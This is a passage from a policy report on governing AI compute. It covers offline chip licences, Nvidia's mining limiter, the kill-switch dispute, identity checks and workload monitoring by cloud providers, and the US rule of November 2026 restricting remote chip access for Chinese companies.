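The second figure is about 2 gigabits per second, which a commercial internet connection can carry. Public training runs of this kind have used much smaller models, so the method might work less well for a model this large. But a cap on link speed designed to stop ordinary training would be far too high to stop this kind.

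The regulator could set a lower cap. Text uses little bandwidth, so 128 chips could still serve many customers over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, although loading an 810-gigabyte model would take nearly two hours. Developers could respond to a lower cap by compressing their corrections or sending them less often.

Smaller pods would help more, since in low-communication training each pod has to hold a complete copy of the model. Eight H100s together have 640 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to hold even the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits. But a single Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips has about 20,700 gigabytes, which is probably enough to train a copy. For the limit to be effective, pods would have to be much smaller than the racks Nvidia now sells.

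### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold chips with built-in limits on their use. In February 2021, during a shortage of gaming cards, it released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut mining speed by about half, without slowing games. Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers and offered miners a separate line of chips. It extended the limiter to other new cards that May.

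By May 2022, about 15 months after the launch, miners could get back the full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which removed most of the reason for the limiter.

The episode suggests that a chipmaker can restrict mass-market hardware quickly if it has a commercial reason to. It also suggests that a limit based on firmware and drivers won't last long when thousands of owners can earn money by defeating it, because a method that one person finds can work for everyone.

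Petrie expects an offline licence to be simpler to build than the mining limiter because it doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another. For the same reason, an owner can't escape it by disguising the job. But an AI chip is worth many times as much as a gaming card, and the people trying to unlock it might work for a large company or a government.

Chipmakers may have other uses for such controls. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that Nvidia could use them to keep gaming cards out of AI data centres, which the company has tried to do through its driver licence since 2017.

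### How long the hardware would take

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a chipmaker could build a proof of concept of the firmware licence in three months and a sturdier version in six. In the best case, the licence could be on chips within a year.

Stronger hardware takes much longer. Ansari says on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread, using figures from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. At a total of about five and a half to eight years, a programme that began in December 2026 would take effect between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Most of the difficulty is in protecting the chip against physical tampering.

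Petrie and Aarne reached a similar range for FlexHEG parts built into the chip or its circuit board. They estimate one to four years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The second estimate assumes that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing as fast as it has. Older chips can stay useful for other work well after that.

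Adding parts to existing servers could take two to four years if they fit easily. Petrie and Aarne favour using the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already replaces Nvidia's version with its own, so a third party might be able to do the same. Petrie and Aarne suggest a research project costing $10 million to $100 million. Their original goal of deployment at scale by 2027 now looks very unlikely. NVLink traffic inside a server doesn't pass through the network card, and a sophisticated owner might fake the data the card reads from a chip's memory.

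Prototypes so far cover only parts of these systems. One FlexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use in detail. Researchers have also used Nvidia's existing security features to test a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. But in April 2026 Ansari placed on-chip metering, including Petrie's blocks and FlexHEG, in a category that lacks working prototypes.

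Two companies, Tamper Sec and Earendil, are working on physical protection for AI hardware. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a newsletter post that mentions both, puts the strongest protection about a year earlier than CNAS's timeline does, though its author is quite uncertain about this. Better AI programming tools could speed up development of the firmware and the checking software, but they would do less to shorten the years it takes to manufacture new chips and replace old ones.

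CNAS recommends introducing controls built into chips before tamper-proof chips are ready. Chipmakers would first add firmware licences to chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. They would then make tamper-evident hardware for countries where inspectors can visit, and work towards tamper-proof chips for everywhere else.

### The dispute over kill switches

At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China questioned Nvidia and demanded documents about an alleged way to shut down its H20 chips remotely, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied the claim in a blog post within days, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

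Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also warned American policymakers who wanted built-in controls. Reber argued that a kill switch is a permanent flaw that hackers would try to exploit, and pointed to the security holes that researchers found in the Clipper Chip of the 1990s. He said features such as remote wiping on a phone are different because they are optional and the user controls them. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

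Reber's security argument is strongest against a switch that is hidden or that an outside message can trigger. It is weaker against an offline licence, because the owner knows about the licence and nobody can send a signal to end an allowance early. A thief with the regulator's key could unlock chips but couldn't shut them down. Losing the key would be worse, because every chip that depended on it would stop as its allowance ran out. Petrie therefore proposes keeping backup copies of the key in several places and issuing licences that last long enough to outlast a network failure.

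The parking-brake comparison is harder to answer, because with a licence someone other than the owner decides whether the chip runs. Nvidia's mining limiter also restricted owners, but Nvidia announced it before they bought the cards, and it never switched a card off.

In December 2024, eight months before Reber's post, CNAS argued that built-in controls can be good or bad. It contrasted the Clipper Chip with Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that protects customers' privacy. The comparison is limited because Apple's module largely protects an owner from thieves and malicious software, while a licence is meant to restrain the owner.

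Petrie, Aarne and colleagues deal with abuse more directly. They want the guarantee processor's design to be public, so that owners and foreign governments can take random samples apart and compare them with the plans. The circuit that responds to tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely. Changes to the rules could require signatures from several governments. A "baseline ruleset" could also guarantee that an unlicensed chip can still do some work, such as running in a small cluster or serving a model that regulators have approved. Owners who accept none of this could use FlexHEG only to prove what they have done, without letting it stop the chip.

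Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that these protections have limits. Regulators couldn't force owners to update a baseline ruleset, so a loophole in it might stay open permanently. If the baseline allows too much, the licence restricts little. The original FlexHEG idea also included a permanent ban on future rules that would make chips report back to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues think such a ban is probably not feasible in early versions, because someone would have to define "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for firmware to recognise them.

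Open designs would help most in answering the accusation China made in 2025, that a chip contains a function its maker denies, because buyers could inspect the chip themselves. They wouldn't make a disclosed licence more acceptable to a Chinese buyer, because a foreign regulator could still let the licence expire.

Congress isn't pushing for this kind of control either, and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches. A licence scheme is therefore more likely to start as a deal with chipmakers than as a legal requirement. Both CNAS and Petrie suggest that the government let chipmakers sell to customers they otherwise couldn't supply, in return for building in the controls.

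## How cloud providers can identify customers and watch workloads

A company that rents out AI chips can already do much of what a licence built into the chip is meant to do. It knows who is paying, records how long each customer uses each chip, and can suspend an account the same day. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, contrast this with exporting the chip, where a licence governs the first destination but officials have no direct control over where the chip goes next. A cloud provider keeps the chip and can withdraw access at any time. Suspending an account won't recover a model that the customer has already copied elsewhere, so suspension works best before training is finished.

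### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in combating money laundering. It describes four roles for providers and assesses how feasible each was at the time.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect customers' models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunists, inadequate against state-backed hackers |
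| Record keeper | Record who used how much computing capacity | High, since providers already do this |
| Verifier | Check who the customer is, what kind of job it runs and how much compute the job takes | Likely for large jobs, but checking the training data would require access to it |
| Enforcer | Limit or suspend customers who break the rules | High for a whole account, not yet possible for one particular model |

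In many cases, providers would keep these records and share them with the government only when officials produced a warrant or the provider suspected a violation. Providers could report very large training runs automatically. They might also refuse to start such a run until the customer showed that it had notified the government.

When Heim and colleagues wrote, US officials had no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be misused. The enforcer role would therefore need new law, and the researchers suggest it include a way for customers to appeal.

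### Identity checks above a size threshold

The most detailed plan for customer identity checks came a few months earlier, in Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The plan would apply the checks only to customers whose total compute passes a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 to start with, and reviewing it regularly. They reported that training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so a customer spending that much could afford to comply.

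Above the threshold, the provider would collect:

- the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and board members
- the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it
- a general description of what the computing is for, and details of anyone the customer rents it on to

The provider would check the answers against government registers. It would report customers who appear on sanctions or export-control lists, have strong ties to a country of concern, or ask for far more compute than leading models need. A customer that couldn't explain where its money came from might lose access. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also have regulators inspect the provider's identity records, usage logs and system settings.

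Egan and Heim modelled the scheme on banking. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion, as customers split large cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Cloud customers could similarly split their workloads to stay under a compute threshold.

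### One customer on the way to 10^26 operations

A provider that has to watch for training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, can estimate a customer's operations from the chip-hours it already records for billing by assuming a utilisation rate. At 40% utilisation, the threshold corresponds to about 70 million H100-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold.

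| Share of threshold | H100-hours | Day reached with 16,000 chips | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 million | 91 | First warning |
| 80% | 56 million | 146 | Second warning |
| 100% | 70 million | 182 | Access ends unless the customer has passed the identity checks |

With an order this large, the provider would probably start the checks before the customer used any chips, because a customer spending about $320 million on computing would talk to a sales team first. The warnings matter more for a customer that starts small and keeps adding chips.

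The total is only an estimate, because a bill doesn't show which number format the customer used. Training in 8 bits at the same utilisation would double the speed, so the customer would pass 10^26 operations at about 35 million hours, just as the provider issued its first warning. To be certain of catching every such run in time, the provider could assume 8-bit arithmetic at peak speed, but that would lower its limit to 14 million hours, which this customer would reach on day 36.

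The estimate can also be too high, because developers use compute on experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim think total use could be two to four times what the final training run takes. A customer that used 70 million hours might therefore have a model trained with only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 operations, well under California's threshold. The provider has good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't have proof of a violation.

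Heim and colleagues give the example of a customer who reaches the threshold by using 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the chip's 16-bit speed, that would produce about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and 38,000 chips would be enough to reach the threshold. Providers would therefore have to look at more customers than the example implies.

### What a provider can infer without reading code or data

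A provider can suspect a large training run from the order alone, since few customers need 16,000 chips joined by fast links for anything else. Once the job starts, the provider can look for the regular activity typical of training. Heim and colleagues also expect a frontier training run to exchange little data with the internet, whereas a finished model answering the public's questions would exchange data all day.

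Six commercial providers, interviewed between October 2023 and February 2024, told Heim and colleagues that they often collect this kind of information already, to improve their service. It varies in how easily a customer can falsify it:

- **Names, addresses and payment details:** a customer can fake much of this.
- **Chips rented and hours used:** these are very hard to fake, because the provider's own systems record them.
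- **Power use and network traffic:** a customer can disguise these, but usually at some cost in speed.
- **Code, training data and settings:** providers generally don't collect these at all.

Traffic between servers also shows which chips are working together. If the customer says it is training ten small models but data keeps flowing among all 16,000 chips, the provider can ask why. Heim and colleagues recommend this combination of a customer's declaration, an automatic check and a human follow-up. Without the follow-up, a classifier's false alarm could lead the provider to report an innocent company to a regulator.

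Providers can see less when a customer rents "bare metal", meaning whole servers without the provider's management software. The customer then controls all the software on the server, including any that monitors the chips' activity. The provider can still use billing records, network traffic and power readings.

The provider could not learn from any of this what data went into a model or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. A customer might eventually prove these things through attestation, but Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

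### Executive Order 14110 and the proposed identity rule

US policy on identifying cloud customers began as an effort to stop foreign hackers from renting servers anonymously. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify who was opening accounts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended this policy to AI.

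The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), contained two provisions on computing capacity. One required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Secretary chose another definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had links above 100 gigabits per second, and could perform 10^20 operations per second. The order didn't specify a number format, so 50,000 H100s would have met the computing threshold at their 8-bit peak, compared with 100,000 at 16 bits.

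The other provision required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models. The order's interim definition covered a model only if its training run exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the 10^20 standard. A foreign company could therefore have trained a 10^26-operation model on 16,000 rented H100s in six months without triggering a report, because the cluster was too small.

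The department proposed its rule on 29 January 2024. The rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and the people who ultimately own or control them, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. Providers and resellers would have had one year to set up an identification programme once the rule was final, Mondaq reports.

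A provider would also have had 15 calendar days to report a foreign customer's large training run, counted from the transaction or from when the provider learned of it. Nixon Peabody's *overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that such a run had happened or would happen, so a provider couldn't avoid reporting by ignoring signs in its billing records. The proposal left the technical definition of a large model to the Commerce Secretary, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

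The identity checks covered all foreign customers, however little they rented. Critics said this would do little to stop hackers, and would harm privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive. Egan and Heim had suggested a tiered version, with light checks for everyone and thorough checks for customers above the compute threshold.

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal duty to report clusters. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal in March 2025, when AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, collected its text. The rule's older legal basis, Order 13984 of 2021, survives. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) lists Order 14110 as revoked but mentions no revocation of Order 13984. The department could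 still use Order 13984 to require identity checks, but the instruction to report training runs came from Order 14110 and would need a new mandate.

Some narrower duties apply. Under the January 2026 export rule, a Chinese company that buys licensed H200s must screen anyone who will use them remotely, and a rule from November 2026 restricts renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. The EU AI Act puts its compute-based duties on developers, not the companies that rent them chips. A separate EU directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, about what 700 H100s draw, to report their power capacity, energy use and data traffic. These reports can help officials find large sites, but they don't show who is using the chips.

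### Customers who divide their work or rent through others

A customer can stay below a provider's threshold by switching providers during a training run. If the company with 16,000 H100s moved to a new provider every month, it could finish the model in six months without any provider issuing a warning, because each would record only about 11.5 million chip-hours, or 16% of the threshold.

Heim and colleagues suggest measuring the rate of computing as well as the total, which is a good answer to this version of the trick. A provider can see on the first day that 16,000 linked chips could reach 10^26 operations in six months, and start the identity checks then. It may also notice the customer copying several terabytes of data out of the cluster at the end of each month.

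Customers that use many providers at once are harder to catch. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that splitting training this way would be impractical, because a new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last. To stay under a threshold set just above existing models, a developer would have to spread the next one over more than ten providers, and few providers have that much capacity. The argument has since weakened. Low-communication training lets distant clusters work on one model, at least at the sizes that developers have tried publicly, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations.

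Providers could compare their customer lists. Ansari expects identity checks to need only near-term engineering work and sees coordination between providers as the main difficulty. American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other, although the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause a problem. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. This method would miss a developer that used a different shell company at each provider, unless the lists also included the real owners.

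Resellers also make it harder for cloud providers to know who is using their chips. A provider that rents 16,000 chips to a reseller sees one customer, whether the reseller has one client or a thousand. Executive Order 14110 addressed this by having American providers stop serving any foreign reseller that didn't report its clients' large training runs. This gives resellers a strong incentive to report, but providers still have to trust what resellers tell them about who their clients are.

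### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

How intrusive monitoring is depends on what the provider looks at. Chip-hours reveal nothing about a model's contents, and the customers above a high threshold are nearly all large companies. European data protection law mainly protects individuals, so Heim and colleagues expect it to place fewer limits on records about those companies. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) raises constitutional objections to schemes that would require access to encrypted data or force providers to build a way to decrypt it. Those objections are much weaker against a scheme based on bills and network traffic.

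Usage records can still be commercially sensitive. Outsiders have overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses, for example, and a competitor could learn the true figure from a provider's records. Foreign customers may also object to an American company reporting on them to the US government. The EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would then share some information with the US.

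Monitoring how customers run finished models would be more intrusive than monitoring training. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that checking individual queries directly affects users' privacy. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring content on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. It considers watching for unusually heavy use instead, which might reveal someone using AI to search for flaws in software, but says such use may not stand out. Providers would also miss people who run downloadable models on their own hardware.

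The burden on small providers depends on the threshold. A provider with 1,000 H100s, all rented to one customer, would need eight years to supply the 70 million chip-hours needed for 10^26 operations. It could safely be exempt from a rule with that threshold, unless a customer split a training run across several providers. The same customer would reach 10^25 operations in about ten months. A rule covering every foreign account, like the 2024 proposal, would affect even the smallest provider. Such duties can become expensive. American financial institutions, which have similar duties, spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Heim and colleagues warn that heavy requirements could strengthen the largest cloud companies, and suggest that the government help develop free checking tools.

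### Providers with a stake in the developer

A provider is poorly placed to monitor a customer when it gains from that customer's success. Google trains models in its own data centres. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and supplies it with computing, and Amazon and Google have done the same with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues note that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. These companies are also the most likely to train the largest models, where accurate reporting matters most.

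Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing, so a company couldn't avoid them by claiming it has no customer. They also propose direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and licences for providers. Egan and Heim would add financial rewards for employees who report violations. In the longer term, governments could require more independence between providers and the developers they supply, or use competition law to limit the closest partnerships.

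Inspectors could also require a provider to account for the time of every chip it owns, as Baker and colleagues propose for developers. If a provider with 100,000 H100s claimed that 30% of them had been idle for 90 days, those 65 million chip-hours would be almost enough for a secret run of 10^26 operations. Idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, so inspectors could check the claim against the electricity meter.

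## US limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy H100s could rent them in another country. Cloud providers, many in Southeast Asia, bought the chips, kept them in their own data centres and let Chinese developers use them over a network. A Bureau of Industry and Security rule restricted this remote access from 19 November, though lawyers doubt that the bureau has the authority for every part of the rule.

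### How renting became the alternative to buying

In January 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security advised that export rules don't cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

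This advice became important for AI once the chips needed licences. In October 2023 the bureau stopped Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries, and many turned to renting, as The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* describes. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review (2026). China Digital Times' *As Export Controls Fuel Domestic Innovation, China’s AI Industry Closes Gap* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers carried training data to chips in Malaysia on hard drives packed in suitcases.

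The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes caps for many countries and an exemption for up to 26.9 million TPP of computing power per customer per year, about 1,700 H100s. The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) reports that the administration said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and harmed diplomatic relations. In guidance issued the same day, the Commerce Department warned that supplying a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for weapons or military-intelligence use. Mondaq's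 *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* adds that a foreign company doing such training could be put on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. The guidance made suppliers more cautious but did not limit ordinary commercial renting.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips or servers to get a licence if they know the hardware is going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP is a chip's speed adjusted for bit length, and the aggregate is the sum for all the chips. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. Officials review applications case by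 case.

The rule also covers indirect customers. A data centre might rent chips to a European company that trains models for a Chinese one, takes part in the training, or supplies it with models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this counts as access "for" the Chinese company if the exporter has reason to know about it.

**Linked data centres.** The bureau counts data centres together if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole", so a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting capacity between them. A digital link is enough. Read literally, this could cover much of a large cloud company's worldwide network. The limit has no exception for American operators, so an American company's data centre in Singapore would need a licence on the same terms as a local company's.

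The chip seller must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to show it to the bureau. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies from the restricted countries, which makes it harder for a Chinese developer to rent chips through a spin-off. US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The Commerce Department never finished its 2024 rule on identifying cloud customers, but it can now get similar information about foreign data centres through their suppliers.

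If a data centre starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies after its chips arrive, the bureau treats the change as a new transfer. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original shipment. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that sellers who ship without a licence must warn recipients of this rule.

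Data centres that already rented large amounts of capacity to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Guidance from 1 December gives the deadline as 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

**Recommender systems.** Capacity used only for a "commercial recommender system" doesn't need a licence under the new limit, but the exporter must report the arrangement. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to rank products and posts. The exception doesn't cover any system that generates text, images, software or other new content, even if it also makes recommendations.

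Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties, products, quantities and total processing performance (TPP). A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for its chips even if it has no Chinese customers, while an American competitor in Malaysia may not need one.

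The same rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. Factories and packaging companies can no longer clear a chip by counting its transistors if its designer is in China or has a Chinese parent company, unless the bureau has approved or authorised the designer.

### How much computing 12 million TPP provides

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so 757 of them stay just within the limit. Dividing the limit by 16 bits gives their combined peak speed:

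12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second

At 40% utilisation, a year of continuous work comes to:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the European threshold of 10^25. The answer depends on the number format because the limit applies to a chip's rated speed, not the operations a customer performs. The next table assumes 40% utilisation.

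| | Chips within the limit | 16-bit training, FLOP a year | 8-bit training, FLOP a year | 4-bit training, FLOP a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 757 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 | Not supported |
| Blackwell Ultra | 200 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

For the same total processing performance (TPP), a customer who trains in 16 bits gets a third less computing power from Blackwell Ultra chips than from H100s, because Blackwell Ultra's TPP is based on its very high 4-bit speed. A developer who did a whole training run in 4 bits could match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B in a year, though training at such low precision is difficult.

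The table uses a TPP of 60,000 for Blackwell Ultra. The National Law Review uses 54,000 for the B300 version, which would allow 222 chips. The difference matters to a provider that rents whole racks of 72 chips, since three racks exceed the limit at 60,000 but not at 54,000.

The limit leaves enough computing power for fine-tuning, experiments and training models well below the frontier. It also allows companies to run trained models on a fair scale, as 757 H100s can hold the parameters of 68 copies of Llama 3.1 405B in memory. But a frontier training run would take far too long. Training Llama 3.1 405B on those chips would take almost four years, and reaching 10^26 operations in 16 bits would take more than ten years. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which together have a TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the limit.

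Algorithmic progress will make the same capacity more useful each year. At the sixfold annual reduction in required compute that Ho and colleagues estimated, 10^25 operations at the end of 2027 would achieve what took 6 × 10^25 a year earlier.

The bureau set the limit per supplier, not per customer. If 20 Chinese companies each rent 50 H100s from one data centre, their combined total of 1,000 exceeds the limit. But one Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without any provider exceeding it. At 40% utilisation, those 7,000 chips could do almost 9 × 10^25 operations a year. Low-communication training might let the company train one model on all of them, although the bureau could argue that this makes the sites "linked".

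The rule has two more gaps. The National Law Review points out that the rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. The total also counts only controlled hardware, so gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 D, which fall below the export limits for chips of their kind, appear not to count.

### The dispute over the bureau's authority

The bureau's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau has a good case for refusing a licence for a new chip because of how the buyer plans to use it, since the chip would be exported. Its case is weaker for a chip that has already been in a Malaysian data centre for two years. When the operator accepts a Chinese customer, the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only a service, which the bureau had earlier advised was not covered by the export rules.

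The bureau answers that changing from a permitted to a prohibited use is itself a transfer within the country. WilmerHale still sees an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority and finds it unclear whether the 2018 Act supports all of the rule. It also notes that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition behind the 90-day licences. The bureau had earlier urged Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access, which suggests that it once thought it needed new legislation.

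Companies also dispute what the law was before November. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The bureau now says this always covered chips exported on a Chinese company's behalf, for example if that company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

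Together, the new limit and the bureau's reading of the 2023 rule produce these results for a foreign data centre that buys H100s to serve one Chinese company:

| Data centre's H100s | Rented to the Chinese company | Above the new limit? | Covered by the 2023 rule, as the bureau reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 (30%) | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 600 (60%) | No | Yes |
| 1,600 | 700 (44%) | No | No |

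A small data centre can therefore need a licence even though it stays below 12 million TPP.

The wording plausibly supports the bureau's reading. If a provider buys 1,000 chips because a Chinese customer has agreed to rent them all, it is natural to say it bought them "for" that customer. The reading is also consistent with the 2009 advice, which concerned the service and not the earlier shipment of hardware. But the 2023 text didn't expressly mention renting, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) concludes that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. A company facing a penalty over a 2024 deal could reasonably argue that it had no fair warning of the 50% test.

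### What Congress could settle

The Remote Access Security Act would expand the 2018 law so that the bureau could restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips and other technologies through cloud services. The bill has some support from both parties but has not become law. If passed, it would largely settle whether the bureau can control these services in future. Depending on the final wording, it could also cover chips in American data centres. It would probably not settle the argument about 2023, and companies might cite it as evidence that the bureau lacked the power before.

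The AI OVERWATCH Act could limit remote access first if the annual defence bill passes with the White House's provisions on overseas data centres. If the provisions set the limits in statute, companies could no longer argue that they exceed the bureau's authority, and a later administration couldn't drop them as easily as this one dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. If Congress instead tells the bureau to write the limits, companies could still challenge the details.

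### Early effects on Chinese developers

Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, appears to be among the most exposed companies because it rents its training capacity and prefers overseas providers. It usually has a major release every six months. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas access, according to a person with knowledge of its operations cited in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person thought Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027.

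The rule doesn't cut off all access, so this is Moonshot's worst case. The company has stepped up its search for capacity in Europe, where the limit of 12 million TPP also applies, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It has also dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information. At Nebius's October price of $9.50 an hour per B300, that sum would rent about 1,800 of them for a year. This is nine times the 200 that the limit allows, given that each B300 has a TPP of 60,000.

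Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of Reuters' sources said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The source also blamed American companies' stronger defences against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that those defences affect post-training and smaller releases sooner, while limits on remote access mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Much of the rule's effect may therefore not show until well into 2027.

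Chip suppliers reacted faster. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, according to a Financial Times report cited by Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. The article also reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall about nine months behind American ones, compared with three to six months in September, though the estimate is based largely on the crackdown on distillation.

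Developers that already use Huawei's Ascend chips can adapt more easily to the limits. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei, while Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Companies that build products on existing models have noticed little effect because few of them train their own, according to the founder of one such company quoted by The Straits Times.

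### Objections and the government's reasons

The bureau defends the rule as a logical extension of its controls on the chips themselves. A Chinese developer can train the same model on 3,000 H100s whether they are in Shanghai or Johor, so it can easily get around a control on possession alone. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the uses the bureau wants to prevent: faster development of weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and disruption of the global military balance.

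The rule could also backfire by driving developers from rented chips to smuggled ones, which no cloud provider can monitor or withdraw. Case-by-case licences could reduce this risk, since the bureau can attach conditions to the rentals it approves. How much they help will depend on how many applications the bureau approves and how quickly.

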